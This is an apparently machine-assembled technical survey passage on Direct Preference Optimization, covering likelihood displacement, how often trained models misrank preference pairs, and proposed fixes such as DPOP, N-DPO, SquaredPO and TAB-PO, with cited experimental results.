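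The dot product tends to be large when the responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in one word in the middle. To first order, the probabilities of the tokens before that word don't change, and the preferred word becomes more likely. The identical tokens after it become less likely, if the model gave them a higher probability after the preferred word than after the rejected one. Suppose a later token has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.8 after the rejected one. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.1 after the preferred word and 0.2 after the rejected one. The downward push is therefore twice as large as the upward push, and the token becomes less likely after both words.

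Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and with a longer shared ending its probability fell further. This matches the token-by-token analysis, but they acknowledge that the dot product never exceeded the limit set by their condition in these runs. They suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose.

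### Where the probability goes

Their proof that the log-probability of a preferred one-token answer does not fall assumes that the network's internal states stay fixed. When all parameters are trained, even a one-token answer's log-probability can fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the preferred responses' log-probability while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

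A small model with invented numbers shows how training can make an answer with the opposite meaning more likely. Suppose the output rows for "Yes", "No" and "Never" are the single numbers 1, −1 and −2, where higher numbers mean more agreement. A token's logit is its row times the internal state, which starts at 0, so each word has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. When the state reaches 1, the log-probability of "No" is 1 higher than that of "Never", as intended. But the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.11 and that of "Never" to 0.04, while that of "Yes" has risen to 0.84.

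Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
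| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The largest drop, in the last row, is the harmless one. The drops are catastrophic when the preferred and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, because the difference between them then points in a direction unrelated to their shared meaning.

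For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score that has the same form as the condition for gradients. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal states over all positions in the two responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

In models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score, the probability of the preferred responses fell most for the groups with the highest scores and rose for those with the lowest. Neither the number of differing tokens nor the similarity of the two final states predicted the fall. Pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher because the score sums over positions and nearly all the dot products are positive.

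The most worrying experiment used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals. For over 70% of requests, both responses were already refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised similarity scores prevented the drop.

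Probability can also concentrate on tokens the model already favours. At positions that only the rejected response reaches, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected token without directly raising that of a preferred one. This raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a step of size 1 against the last one changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002, so only the most likely token gains. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports such a concentration in Pythia 410M, while the probabilities of both responses in the pair declined.

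### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

Chat models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), a separate group from the one behind *S2T-RLHF*, measured how often a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Public chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on a range of common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four models ranked 40 to 42% of pairs correctly by summed log-probability and 53 to 54% by average log-probability. The sums probably do worse than chance because preferred responses are usually longer.

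This isn't the accuracy of DPO's own score, which subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues consider the raw ranking more important in practice because the model writes text according to its probabilities, not according to the ratio. But even the ideal DPO model wouldn't rank every pair correctly. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer one response, that model satisfies

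$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.73$ and $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is about 21,000, which adds about 10 to the difference in log-probability. If the rejected response started 20 ahead, it should still be about 10 ahead after perfect training. Chen and colleagues estimate that the ideal models would still rank 93 to 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly by summed log-probability, taking the median over several values of $\beta$. The estimate treats unanimous labels as almost certain preferences, which tends to raise the figure, but the gap of more than 50 points is too large to attribute to the ideal model alone.

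Chen and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability higher by $c$, the ranking becomes correct only when the pair's loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For $\beta=0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.13 when $c=20$, and to below 0.007 when $c=50$. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that the model had ranked correctly from the start.

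A correct ranking doesn't ensure good writing either. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but as the model's parameters moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### When a fall is no surprise

Defenders of DPO can reply that preferred responses often ought to lose probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument from KL divergence that this is inevitable. The log-ratio, averaged over text sampled from the reference model, equals minus the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model, so it can't be positive. In the earlier example with two possible tokens at each step, reference text lost about 0.02 in log-probability per token, which adds up over 250 tokens to the fall of 5 in the opening example.

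The argument is strongest when the preferred responses came from people or other models. In that case, developers often fine-tune the reference model on those responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, until the responses resemble the model's own text. After that, almost any change to the model lowers the responses' average log-probability.

But "inevitable" is too strong, because the preferred responses became more likely in some of the experiments above. The refusals also weaken this defence, since they came from the model itself and still lost probability to harmful answers. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models, the preferred ones became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. So we can't tell whether a fall in the responses' probability is harmless just from knowing who wrote them.

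The evidence is clearer that output quality can improve despite the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.8% to 21.7%, even though the preferred responses lost probability. Most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10. A single token like that lowers the sum by twice as much as in the opening example, while the rest of the response may remain as likely as before. A slight decline at every token could produce the same sum but affect the model's writing very differently.

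### Responses outside the data

In the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho objects that the DPO loss covers only the responses in the dataset, while users receive responses that the trained model writes. Nothing in the loss makes a good response in the data more likely than arbitrary text that nobody has judged. Cho proposes averaging the loss over pairs drawn from the current model. The gradient then has an additional term, because changing the model also changes which pairs it produces. The post has sign errors, but with the usual positive loss, this term shifts probability away from pairs with a high loss.

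The objection doesn't depend on the proposed remedy, which is expensive because someone must judge new pairs throughout training. One could reuse old pairs by weighting each according to how much more or less likely its two responses have become. In the opening example, the weight would be $e^{-5}\times e^{-13}$, or about 15 in a billion, so the pair would have almost no effect. Cho expects the variance of such an estimate to grow quickly, and offers no experiments. The additional term also treats both responses in a pair alike, so it favours pairs that the model can rank easily, whether or not the responses are good.

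In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which penalizes departures from the reference model only on the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data, the best solution to this objective cuts each response in the data to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This is because each response in the data contributes $t\log t$ to the penalty, where $t$ is its new probability divided by its reference probability, and $t\log t$ is lowest at $t=1/e$. The proof shows that the loss doesn't prevent this bad solution, but not that training will find it, since the ordinary objective leads to the same loss.

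### Keeping whole responses likely

A simple remedy is to add an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred response. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m-\lambda\max(0,\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x))\big)$$

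In the opening example with $\lambda=2$, the penalty is 10, so the loss rises from 0.0003 to 2.13. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Reddit summaries, DPOP and three other methods with a likelihood term all made the preferred responses more likely. Because the penalty depends on the sum of the token log-probabilities, one token's probability can still fall sharply if those of other tokens rise enough to offset it.

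Im and colleagues hold the pair's combined probability steady instead. Suppose three possible responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data prefer B to A. If A and B keep their total of 0.7, C stays at 0.3. Their method, N-DPO, averages the DPO score over tokens and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

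where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. These means can add up to more than 1, so the penalty doesn't literally preserve the pair's probability. It is computed from whole responses, but its gradient is largest for the least likely tokens, where much of the fall occurs.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The third column gives the average change, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and the last column gives the accuracy of the model's length-averaged score on UltraFeedback pairs.

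| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Change on benchmarks | Accuracy as scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.84 | | |
| DPO | 21.72 | −3.25 | 74.71 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 4.12 | +0.53 | 37.67 |
| DPOP | 15.92 | +1.38 | 61.92 |
| N-DPO | 24.97 | +3.04 | 77.20 |

N-DPO also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, by 1.8 and 0.9 points. Im and colleagues describe the gain on Llama as over 20%, but it is 15% based on the figures in the table. Adding the same penalty to SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama from 26.7% to 25.5%, though other benchmark results improved. When both responses are poor, holding the pair's total constant is also the wrong goal, because the model should write something else.

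The two methods that directly support the preferred response did worse than plain DPO, both on AlpacaEval 2 and as scorers, so making good responses more likely isn't enough either. These methods may be more useful where displacement is clearly harmful. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusal rates, although filtering the pairs raised them further.

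Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, changes the score by multiplying the summed log-ratio by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so a response's score falls much faster as the response becomes less likely. If $\beta=1$ and the preferred response's log-probability stays the same, DPO must lower the rejected response's log-probability by 8 to reach a margin of 8, while SquaredPO must lower it by only 1.6. The training signal therefore fades before either response's log-probability has changed much. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found that SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and performed competitively.

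### Protecting single tokens

*TAB-PO* works on individual tokens of the preferred response. Its task is to extract structured records from text, where the right and wrong records share nearly all their formatting and may differ in a single label. The method adds a likelihood loss, averaged over the preferred tokens whose current probability is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{\lambda}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}-\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}),\qquad K=\{t:\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})<\tau\}$$

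Suppose $\tau=0.5$ and a correct record has one label with probability 0.05, while every other token has probability 0.95. The additional loss applies only to the label, where it is 3.0 before multiplying by $\lambda$. DPOP would add no penalty here if the record's total log-probability were still at its reference level. However, the additional loss depends only on a token's current probability, so it wouldn't protect a token that fell from 0.99 to 0.6.

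*TAB-PO* compares its method with six other methods, including DPOP, on two tasks and with models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its method beat the best of the six in 39 of 42 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on clinical messages, its F1 score for detailed labels, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 80.6, compared with 75.6 for DPOP and 74.5 before preference training. These tasks have one correct label at each decision, so raising the probability of an unlikely preferred token is usually right. In conversation, a preferred token can be unlikely because there are many good ways to continue, and the same loss would push the model towards one wording.
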